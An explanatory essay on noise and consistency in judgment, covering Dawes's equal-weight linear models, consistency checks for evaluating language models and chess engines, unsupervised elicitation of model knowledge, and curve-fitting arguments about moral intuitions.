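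Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* gives an example of two quotes for one policy, $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by 55% of their average. Such errors don't necessarily balance out, because the low quote may win business that loses money and the high one may drive a customer away. The insurer can tell that at least one of the quotes is wrong without knowing the right premium.

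Replacing each underwriter with a personal formula would remove that underwriter's day-to-day variation but not these differences. A cautious underwriter's formula would still quote higher premiums than a bold underwriter's. Underwriters also disagree about which customers are riskier, and *Noise* says this kind of disagreement is often the largest source of noise. To remove it, the insurer would have to replace all the underwriters with a single formula, which would repeat any mistake on every similar policy.

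### Equal weights

A formula based on an expert combines the expert's choice of cues with the expert's view of how much each one matters. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested how much the second part contributes. For each of several tasks, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that better test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the average correlations with the outcome in four of the tasks:

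| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, predicted by students there | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

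The last column is for regression formulas tested on new cases. The judges' .19 is less reliable than the other figures because it comes from only 23 students.

The models of the judges again beat the judges, but random weights did about as well or better, and equal weights did better still. The models' success therefore owed little to the judges' sense of which cues mattered most, since it was enough to add up sensible cues with each counted in the right direction.

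Equal weighting is simple in the statistician's sense of having few adjustable parameters. A regression on the 11 MMPI scales has to estimate 11 weights, and with too few cases it will overfit. Dawes reports that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before it predicts new cases better than equal weights. The Illinois data had 90 students and 10 cues, or 9 students per cue, and equal weights predicted better. Goldberg's data had 78 patients per cue, and regression predicted much better.

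Small errors in the weights usually matter little, because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree. If two cues X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80, and X + Y has a correlation of .95 with each of them. The weights matter more when the cues are negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls from .80 to .50.

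Someone who uses equal weights doesn't need a record of outcomes or an expert's ratings, but must still know which cues are relevant, whether each one should raise or lower the score, and how to put them on a common scale. Dawes compares a graduate applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would favour the first, because the 70-point difference in test scores is much larger than the 0.4-point difference in grades. But if applicants' test scores have a standard deviation of 60 and their grades one of 0.2, the first applicant is ahead by about 1.2 standard deviations on the test and behind by 2 on grades, so the second should rank higher.

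Dawes thinks experts are indispensable for knowing what to look for. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did. The doctors had picked out useful features but were bad at combining them into a rating.

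Sometimes two cues are enough to make a useful prediction. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's example of predicting whether couples are happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. In a later group of 27 people, the difference correlated .40 with how happy they said they were. A researcher in Texas found a correlation of .81, but had people rate their happiness after the counting. One woman decided to get a divorce when she saw her totals, so the counting may have changed the answers it was meant to predict.

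### Equal weights for disputed values

Dawes recommends weighting predictors equally when nobody can measure the goal. A graduate school might want to admit the students who will flourish most in their careers, but it has no precise definition of flourishing and would have to wait 20 years to observe it. It can still be fairly confident that intelligence and past achievement help, so it can add up each applicant's scores for both.

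In Denver, by contrast, people disagreed about what they wanted. In 1974 the police department proposed switching to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered in a bullet. The policymakers named the chance of stopping someone from shooting back, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each quality. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each quality should count, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting them equally. The highest-scoring bullet was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

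That bullet beat the old one whatever the weights, but choosing it over every other bullet depended on them. For eight of the bullets, no single alternative was better on both stopping power and harm, so choosing among the eight required a view of how much each quality mattered. Equal weights also express such a view. The experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly related, so giving stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders equal weight in effect gave harm two thirds of the total. If the policymakers had listed harm as a single quality, equal weights would have given stopping power half.

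### Later reviews

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines results from 78 papers covering 259 sets of conditions and almost 320,000 judgments. The judgments had an average correlation of .55 with the outcome, and the paper estimates that models of the judges would have averaged .64. It calculates the .64 from the components of Goldberg's equation, and notes that a real test would try the models on new cases. The models' advantage was smaller when judges were experienced, had a chance to learn the task, or had to find the cues themselves.

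In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, since few professionals get much of it. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the model's average gain over the judge was .07. They count the model as ahead in 42 tasks, but only 35 of the gains they list are positive, while six are .00 and 11 are negative. The gain averaged .12 for novices and .03 for experts. When they corrected a slightly smaller set of tasks for measurement error, the averages rose to .17 for novices and .22 for experts, so it remains unclear which group benefits more.

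Whether a model beats the judge it imitates can depend on how researchers turn cues into numbers. In a study that Dawes describes, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of firms on average, compared with 72% for models of them, and 77% of the officers beat their own model. The firms' financial ratios were very unevenly distributed, and when Goldberg rescaled them before fitting the models, 72% of the models beat the officers. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 80% of firms, but someone who didn't know which firms had failed might not have known to choose that ratio.

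### Facts the formula leaves out

No formula can include every unusual fact that might matter. An adjuster may discover that a claimant was in hospital on the day he says he crashed his car, but a formula with no cue for this will rate the claim as usual. People find such obvious mistakes hard to forgive. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician was known to do better.

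Dawes's evidence doesn't settle this objection, because it comes from comparisons in which people and formulas had the same cues. There is some evidence from early studies of formulas fitted to outcomes, in several of which clinicians had extra information and still did no better than the formula. One explanation is that people find too many exceptions. Dawes adds that exceptions can be unfair. A college that admits a student with a low score because of some special talent must reject a student with a higher score, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

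These are good reasons to restrict exceptions, but the hospital record is nearly conclusive, and an insurer should not ignore it. The insurer could let adjusters overrule the formula only for facts that they can document and that the cues leave out. Adjusters still could not reweigh the cues already in the formula, which is the part of the job people do badly.

### Variation with a reason

Some of the variation that a formula removes may reflect real differences between cases. An adjuster might treat a large claim on a new policy as suspicious only if the claimant has also moved house recently. A weighted sum can't represent this rule, so replacing her with one discards her departures from the sum as if they were noise. Karelaia and Hogarth found that departures from a model carried more information when the judges were experts. The correlation c in Goldberg's equation averaged .17 for experts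 and .03 for novices.

An insurer can partly separate the adjuster's insight from noise by giving her some of the same claims again after a few months. If she departs from the formula in the same way both times, she is probably following a rule that the formula lacks, and the insurer can add it as a new cue. If her departures change, they are noise. But the insurer can't tell from this test whether a repeated departure is an insight or a prejudice, since she would repeat either one.

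Someone also has to decide which differences are unwanted. In *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman told The Conversation that noise is variability "where you don't want it", and that diversity of opinion is often desirable. Two underwriters should quote the same price for the same policy, but two film critics needn't like the same films. Judges fall somewhere in between. In a study that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. A defendant can fairly call this a lottery. But if the judges differ because reasonable people disagree about the purposes of punishment, averaging their sentences with a formula settles the disagreement without anyone having argued for the result.

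### Tasks with no known outcome

Researchers can show that a model beats a judge only if they know the outcomes, but bootstrapping is meant for cases where nobody knows them. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies without outcome data. Goldberg thought it reasonable to assume that the results would also hold where outcomes are unknown. Camerer (1981) argued in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that the method improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and that people can therefore apply it blindly when outcomes are missing or vague.

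The argument depends on the judge being at least somewhat accurate to begin with. If the judge's departures from the formula contain no insight, Goldberg's equation reduces to

formula's correlation = judge's correlation / s

With s at .8, a judge whose ratings have a correlation of .40 with the truth gets a formula with a correlation of .50. But if an adjuster tends to suspect the honest claimants, and her ratings have a correlation of −.40, removing the noise makes her errors more consistent and the formula's correlation is −.50. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) therefore recommends the method when outcome data are poor and judgments are unreliable, provided that the experts' judgments have some validity. An insurer can measure unreliability by having adjusters rate the same claims again, but without outcomes it has to assume that their judgments have some validity.

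The evidence is also thinnest for the tasks that matter here, which use a subjective standard such as another doctor's opinion. Only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks were of this kind, and their average gain was .03, with a margin of error far larger than that.

Critics told Dawes that the outcomes in these studies, such as grades and diagnoses, were short-term and not very profound, and that judges might do better at predicting what really matters. Dawes replied that the critics had had 25 years to produce an example and had failed. This is a fair reply about outcomes that someone could eventually measure, such as a student's later career. It doesn't work when the objective can't be measured, because nobody could show that judges served it better than their models, even if they did.

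## Checking answers for consistency when no one knows the right answer

We can sometimes prove that an answer is wrong even when nobody can show that one is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a way to do this for AI systems whose answers people cannot grade. An examiner finds a relation that must hold among the true answers to several questions, asks the system each question separately, and checks whether its answers satisfy the relation. If they don't, at least one of them is wrong. Unlike Helzner's measure, this method requires no theory of how the system ought to choose.

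Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite a probability of 0.5. The right probabilities must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.1, so at least one of them is off by 0.05 or more. An examiner who doesn't know the right probabilities can't tell which. If the right probability of the event is 0.6, the first answer is correct and the second is 0.1 too high. If it is 0.5, the second answer is correct and the first is 0.1 too high. Both answers could also be much further off. If the right probability of the event is 0.9, they are off by 0.3 and 0.4.

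A forecaster who answers 0.6 and 0.4 passes the check that the two probabilities add up to 1, but so does one who answers 0.1 and 0.9, and they can't both be right. Passing a check therefore doesn't show that the answers are right. Failing it shows that at least one is wrong, but only if the relation being checked actually holds. If the two questions are whether the home team will win a football match and whether the away team will, the right probabilities add up to less than 1, because the match may be drawn.

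### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues started with chess because programs play it so much better than people that no person can check a program's judgment of a position. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In positions without pawns or castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, these changes shifted the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

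In a position from a master-level game, the chess program Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%, but the estimate fell to 0% after Black played the move Leela recommended. A program can therefore play chess far better than any person and still make mistakes that a beginner can recognise. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as far, the number of failures fell to between a third and a seventh of the original number.

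They also asked for forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two language models that OpenAI has since replaced. The rules required, for example, that the models give matching answers to reworded questions and not predict fewer total Everest climbers by 2040 than by 2036. The table shows how often the models broke each rule badly, on the study's own scale. For an event and its opposite, a bad violation means that the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

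| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Reworded questions | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can move only one way | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

For the last column, Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. This removed most of the contradictions between an event and its opposite, but the model did no better on the other relations, so making a system pass one consistency check may improve little else.

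Their legal test used the records of 1,560 criminal suspects. In 78 cases, GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but approved it when the researchers made the suspect's record worse. An examiner can see that the two decisions together are wrong without knowing who should get bail, but must know that a worse record should never help. As with Sen's dinner guest, the check requires some knowledge of the objective.

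Researchers can check whether rewording a question changes a model's answer without knowing the right answer. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) asked 11 language models the same moral questions in several wordings and compared the rules of thumb behind the answers. They found that all the models were inconsistent.

### Betting against a forecaster

People whose probability judgments are coherent tend to be more accurate on some factual questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They measured a model's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make by exploiting it.

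We can treat the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market, which a trader can move by placing bets. A trader who moves the price of an event from f to p gains log(p/f) dollars if the event happens, and log((1 − p)/(1 − f)) dollars if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. If the prices are 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite, the trader does best to move them to about 0.55 and 0.45, which earns about one cent whatever happens.

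The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability f and an opposite with probability g, it is

score = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

This score is zero only when f and g add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss 1 by the same amount as 0.6 and 0.5, but they score 0.057, more than five times as high. The formula gives more weight to small differences near 0 and 1, since an event with a 1% chance is very different from one with an 11% chance. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure.

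The researchers used ten relations to test forecasters built on eight language models. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles. They knew all the outcomes, so they could compare each forecaster's inconsistency with its average squared error. Across forecasters, inconsistency and error had a correlation of .62 on the website questions and .49 on the news questions.

The relations differed greatly in how well they tracked forecasting error. One of the best was the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule had correlations of .92 and .71 with forecasting error. For the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, the correlations were .60 and −.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that violated this rule less tended to be less accurate.

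Some of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of .55 and .38 with their forecasting errors, not far below the correlations for consistency. The number of forecasters was also small. Still, these results show that passing many varied checks can be evidence of accuracy, though not proof.

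The model o1-mini, which Paleka and colleagues describe as one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed the check on an event and its opposite more than half the time. (They set a stricter threshold than Fluri and colleagues, so this doesn't mean it was worse than GPT-4.)

Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its original answer to fit them. It became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones always brings them closer to the truth, because the theorem is about the total error across all the related answers, and this forecaster reports only one of them. Suppose it moves the probability of an event from 0.6 to 0.55 and the probability of the opposite from 0.5 to 0.45, and the event happens.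 The second probability improves by slightly more than the first worsens, so the total error falls even though the forecast for the event is worse.

### Wrong answers that never change

More recent models usually give the same answer when someone rewords a question, even when that answer is wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three datasets contain professional exam questions, and the fourth contains calculations from financial tables. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the text or adding irrelevant facts, and made three versions of each alteration. They scored how well the answers agreed, from 0 to 1, and checked the answers against the answer key.

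| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But about 90% of answers were consistent, and these included 60% of all the wrong answers. For 77.7% of those wrong answers, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. A firm that accepted only consistent answers would reduce its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

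Demanding perfect consistency would hardly help. It would reduce the share of all answers that were consistent but wrong from 5.24% to 5.05%. (This implies that about 96% of the consistent errors had a perfect score, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 77.7%, but most were uniform on either figure.)

The 23,170 results come from only 800 questions, so a mistake that recurs on one question can count many times. A mistake in the answer key would also make a correct answer look like a consistent error. The proportion varied by dataset, from 48% of errors on the easiest exam to 83% on the calculations.

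These findings matter for majority voting, in which people ask a system the same question several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time with three answers and 84% with five. But if it always gets the same 70% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, voting won't improve its accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' results, about 47% of all errors were uniform in this way, so no vote among the versions could have corrected them.

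Having different models vote may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues compared the two models on 4,264 items and found that both were consistently wrong on 159, compared with about 45 expected if their mistakes had been independent. The excess is partly because some questions are harder than others, but a vote fails whatever the reason for the shared mistake.

*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024) compared 26 older models and found that larger models were more consistent even when they were wrong. As models become more consistent, fewer of their errors will show up as contradictory answers to reworded questions, and examiners will have to find more demanding relations between answers to test.

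### Training a model on its own consistent answers

Researchers also use consistency to train models. A language model trained only to predict text may contain a good deal of information about, for example, which solutions to a maths problem are correct. Developers usually get the model to use this information by training it further on examples that people have labelled, but this doesn't work if people can't tell which labels are right.

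In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search. Without using labels, it searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives the two statements in each contradictory pair confident and opposite values. The pattern is equally consistent if true and false are swapped throughout, so the search doesn't identify which value means true. Researchers choose the interpretation that better matches known answers.

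Patterns other than truth can also meet the consistency requirement. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 critique by Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that the search could instead find whether a statement agreed with the opinion of a character in the prompt.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added the requirement that the labels should be predictable from one another. Their method works like this:

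1. Label a few examples, typically eight, as true or false at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score below. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

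score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others, and α sets how much this counts. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. They compared its accuracy with contrast-consistent search and with training on labels from outside:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Wen and colleagues' method | Outside labels |
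|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

For the first two tasks, the outside labels were the correct answers. For the third, each label was one person's opinion, and the researchers measured accuracy against the majority view of four people. The method was also about 80% accurate at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people.

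Wen and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it did as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another model, not people, gave these scores.

The rule against contradictions was essential for comparing replies. Without it, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless. The method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because that preference was unrelated to how the model judged poems. Anthropic, the AI company where many of the researchers worked, adds that the method doesn't work with long texts.

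### How much the method can recover

The results are somewhat less impressive than they look. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that a much simpler method, which feeds the model's own guesses back to it as examples and removes contradictions, did nearly as well. In training, this method closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on the outside labels. When the training set grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, however, training on outside labels improved accuracy by around 10 points, while the methods without labels mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

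They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the task of comparing replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone without the correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop.

The test on common misconceptions had a different flaw, because its consistency rule used the correct answers. One question is about the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required all the wrong answers to have the same label, so a model that correctly labeled Rome as wrong would also label London and Moscow correctly. The 90.9% in the table is therefore weak evidence of how well consistency works on its own.

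*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole set. A set with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to write down in the most efficient code based on the model's probabilities. The most coherent set therefore also has the shortest description, so consistency and simplicity, in these senses, are the same thing.

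In one example, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to someone having mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to someone having mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. The first combination takes 1.7 bits to encode and the second takes 2.5, so the first is more coherent, even though mustard is more likely than mayonnaise when burgers are considered on their own.

The length of the description depends on what the model has learned, mostly from text that people wrote. The information about correct answers comes from that learning, and the search for coherence only draws it out. Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee of accuracy that is strongest when the model's expectations are close to the truth. They point out that the guarantee covers only the worst case and doesn't show that their method beats others. Pursuing coherence too far can also reduce accuracy. In their experiment with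 a small model, accuracy on maths problems averaged 25% at the start, 46% at the best point of each run and 36% at the end.

Canavan and colleagues tested several of these methods in harder conditions, using a simpler relative of Wen and colleagues' search. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. When they asked whether political statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning rather than truth. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about maths. The researchers noticed these failures because they had the correct labels. They warn that a method could fail unnoticed in real use, where nobody has those labels.

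*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies Wen and colleagues' search to moral judgments. The search's labels matched crowd workers' labels at least 81% of the time for all four models tested on everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. The search did worst on which of two experiences was more pleasant, scoring 60% with one small model and 82% with a much larger one.

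These figures measure agreement with popular opinion, because the answer key consists of the crowd workers' views. If most people share a moral mistake, a model trained on their writing will easily predict that mistake from their other judgments, so a search for coherent labels will tend to keep it.

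## Simple moral theories and unreliable intuitions

Moral philosophers have no answer key either, so they usually test a theory against their intuitions, their immediate judgments about particular cases. For example, most of them think it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, and they count it against a theory if it recommends the killing. Every short theory seems to conflict with some intuition. A philosopher can respond by adding an exception to the theory or deciding that the intuition is mistaken.

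### Moral intuitions as noisy data

Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares choosing a moral theory to fitting a curve to data. A scientist can always find a complicated curve that passes through every data point. But if the measurements contain errors, that curve follows the errors too, and it will often predict new measurements worse than a straight line that misses most of the points by a little. Large errors also make it hard to tell a real bend in the curve from a chance fluctuation. A scientist who expects more error should therefore choose a simpler curve.

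Hanson, an economist, compares choosing moral principles to fitting a curve to data points, with intuitions as the points. Someone who thinks intuitions are very reliable should accept complicated principles that match nearly all of them. The more often they think intuitions are wrong, the more they should prefer a few general principles, even if these conflict with more intuitions.

Suppose a philosopher is comparing the rule "save as many people as you can" with a version that makes an exception for the surgeon. Before she considers the surgeon's case, she thinks the simple rule is four times as likely to be right. If her intuitions about such cases are right with probability r, Bayes' rule gives

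odds in favour of the exception = 1/4 × r/(1 − r)

She should add the exception only if r is above 80%. If r is 95%, the odds are almost 5 to 1 in favour of the exception, and at 60% they are nearly 3 to 1 against it.

Other moral questions are about degree, such as how wrong it is to tell a particular lie on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the theory's verdict has a variance of 1, meaning that its squared error averages 1, and the intuition has an error variance of s². If the two errors are independent and neither leans in a particular direction, the best estimate is a weighted average in which the theory's share is

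weight on the theory = s²/(1 + s²)

When s² is 1, theory and intuition get equal weight. When s² is 9, the intuition is typically wrong by about three points, and the theory gets 90% of the weight. If the lie scores 3 under the theory and 5 by intuition, the best estimate is 4 in the first case and 3.2 in the second.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead developed Hanson's comparison in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He concludes that people who expect more error in their intuitions should rely more on what they believed before consulting them, including their background theories, their hunches and any preference for simplicity.

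That conclusion is weaker than Hanson's, and I think it is right. Noisy intuitions favour simple theories only for people who already thought simple theories were more likely to be true. In the example, doubting her intuitions led the philosopher to the simple theory because she started with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. If she had started out thinking the version with the exception was four times as likely, those doubts would have given her no reason to drop it.

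### Errors that intuitions share

Collecting more intuitions helps if their errors are independent. The average of nine independent intuitions, each with an error variance of 9, has an error variance of 1, so it should get as much weight as the theory. But if nine people all make the same error, their average still has an error variance of 9, and the theory should get 90% of the weight.

Beckstead illustrates the difference with two compasses. The first is often wrong but is as likely to point too far left as too far right, so a walker can find north by averaging many readings. The second always points roughly in the direction of a single reading taken from the first. Averaging more of its readings gives the walker a better estimate of that single reading, but no more information about where north is.

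Philosophers often try to strengthen a counterexample by inventing variations on it. Suppose they invent five versions of the surgeon's case, and the intuition about each is right 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, each version multiplies the odds in favour of the exception by 1.5, so all five move the odds from 4 to 1 against it to almost 2 to 1 in its favour. If all five intuitions come from a single bias, they count as one, and the simple rule remains more likely to be right.

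Trusting a simple theory over the intuitions doesn't help, however, if the theory shares their errors, which can easily happen because philosophers choose theories partly for how well they fit intuitions. Suppose that benefits matter equally whoever receives them, but everyone feels that a benefit to a foreigner is worth half as much. Benefits to foreigners of 2, 4 and 6 units then seem to be worth 1, 2 and 3. The theory "count foreigners at half" has one adjustable number and fits all three intuitions perfectly, so a statistician would find no noise and no sign of overfitting. Fitting a simple theory to intuitions can remove noise but not bias, as with a formula that imitates an insurance adjuster.

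Hanson therefore looks for outside evidence that a whole group of intuitions is unreliable. He proposes two warning signs, both drawn from other philosophers' work. One is that people hold the intuition only because of an accident of history. The other is that the intuition favours the people who hold it, or their group, without their realising it. For instance, many slaveholders may have sincerely believed that slaves could not cope with freedom.

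He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs. On his account, people evolved to look after sick allies to show loyalty. Health care suited this purpose because it was a rare, large expense, but insurance has now made it a regular, small one. He would set aside most intuitions specific to health care and instead apply principles that fit our intuitions about other things. He says this "might, but need not" lead to a theory as simple as utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total well-being.

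The strength of this argument depends on the evolutionary story, and Hanson acknowledges that no account of how human health care evolved is widely accepted. The method also assumes that our other intuitions have more reliable origins. Loyalty to allies may well have influenced what people think about punishment, gifts and war. If so, the principles Hanson brings in from those areas could contain the same bias.

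### When a counterexample should count

Beckstead gives three reasons to think that moral intuitions are often wrong. People in the past accepted practices that now seem monstrous. Psychologists have found that irrelevant factors influence moral judgments. And philosophers have discovered sets of firm moral convictions, especially about how many people there should be, that cannot all be true.

Beckstead concludes that philosophers are too quick to reject a generally successful theory because of one kind of counterexample. Some have given up utilitarianism mainly because it implies that enough headaches would be worse than a death. He compares this to rejecting a curve that fits most of the data because it misses a few points.

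Some counterexamples should still be decisive. According to average utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. Beckstead argues against it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which ten people in hell each have a well-being of −100. Adding ten more people at −90 each raises the average to −95, so the theory implies that adding ten people in agony makes things better. People who liked the theory because they cared more about quality of life than about the number of people never meant to endorse this. They had been thinking about good lives, so the case is also new evidence, and hardly anyone doubts that it is bad to create people who will only suffer.

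Beckstead defends the use of Bayesian methods in moral philosophy against the objection that they belong in science and that moral philosophers work by pure reasoning. He replies that the same methods make sense in mathematics. A student who can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous could check many examples, and if her checks went wrong 20% of the time, she should give less weight to an apparent exception. The comparison is helpful, but the student can eventually look up a proof and find out how good her checks were.

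In the blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson applies his argument to the extreme case where our intuitions are very unreliable. He suggests that we should then trust only the simplest pattern in them, which is that it is usually good for people to get what they want when nobody else cares. For example, if you drop your pencil and want it back, you should pick it up. From this pattern he arrives at something close to economic efficiency, which means satisfying people's wants as far as possible.

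A reader of the post doubted that picking up a pencil was a moral matter. Even if it is, we can't learn from such cases what to do when people want incompatible things. Someone who believes in equal shares and someone who believes in strict property rights would both let you pick up your pencil. Hanson has fitted his curve to cases where nearly all moral theories agree, then extended it to cases where they don't.

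### Overfitting in moral philosophy

Most moral philosophers look for moral laws, universal principles that determine whether acts are right or wrong. One genuine counterexample is enough to refute a law. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers suggests that philosophers also build something less ambitious, a moral model, which takes the facts of a case and predicts whether an act is right. Suppose you believe the right act is always the one that actually turns out best. You can't see the future, so you might use "do what you expect to turn out best" as a model. A moral model can be useful without covering everything, just as the Standard Model of particle physics is useful even though it doesn't cover gravity.

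Models can overfit, and Powers gives an example from Immanuel Kant. Kant held that we must never treat any person merely as a means, a principle that makes no distinction between men and women. Yet he also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives, as most people around him did. Adding this claim to the principle would make it match their judgments, but would also make it more complicated and less accurate. (Powers doesn't claim that Kant actually reasoned in this way.)

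Powers describes several harms of overfitting. A philosopher who overfits gives her theory credit for matching judgments that she altered it to match. With enough alterations, she could match any judgments, even random ones, and imagine that she had found a connection between them. The theory will probably do badly on new questions. For example, if her theory included the claim that husbands are superior to wives, it might seem fair to pay women less or keep them out of public life. And if she always adjusts her theory to fit the judgments, she will never discover that some of them were wrong.

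Powers argues that philosophers still work in a way that invites overfitting. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may divert the trolley but may not stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. Philosophers have proposed many principles to explain the difference and invented further cases to refute them. The index of one book by Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases. In a case from another of her books, a tractor is also heading for the five people, and diverting the trolley saves them only because the body of the person on the side track stops the tractor.

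Statisticians guard against overfitting by setting aside some of their data and testing the theory on it afterwards. Powers is unsure how philosophers would choose which intuitions to set aside, or whether they have enough good ones to spare. I think the test would have a more basic limitation even with plenty of good intuitions, because a theory that correctly predicts the ones set aside has captured what people think, including any errors they share. Weather forecasters can check their predictions against the actual weather, while philosophers can only check a theory against more intuitions. Powers acknowledges this difference between ethics and science but does not try to resolve it.

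Powers thinks that simplicity should only break ties between theories that are equally good in other respects, because a more complicated theory may explain more. Powers also thinks that philosophers should be most willing to revise a model in response to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. For example, the rule "you can harm one person to save many" generates both the side-track case and the footbridge case. Powers suspects that the tractor case would need a more complicated rule, so a model that gets it wrong may not need revising.

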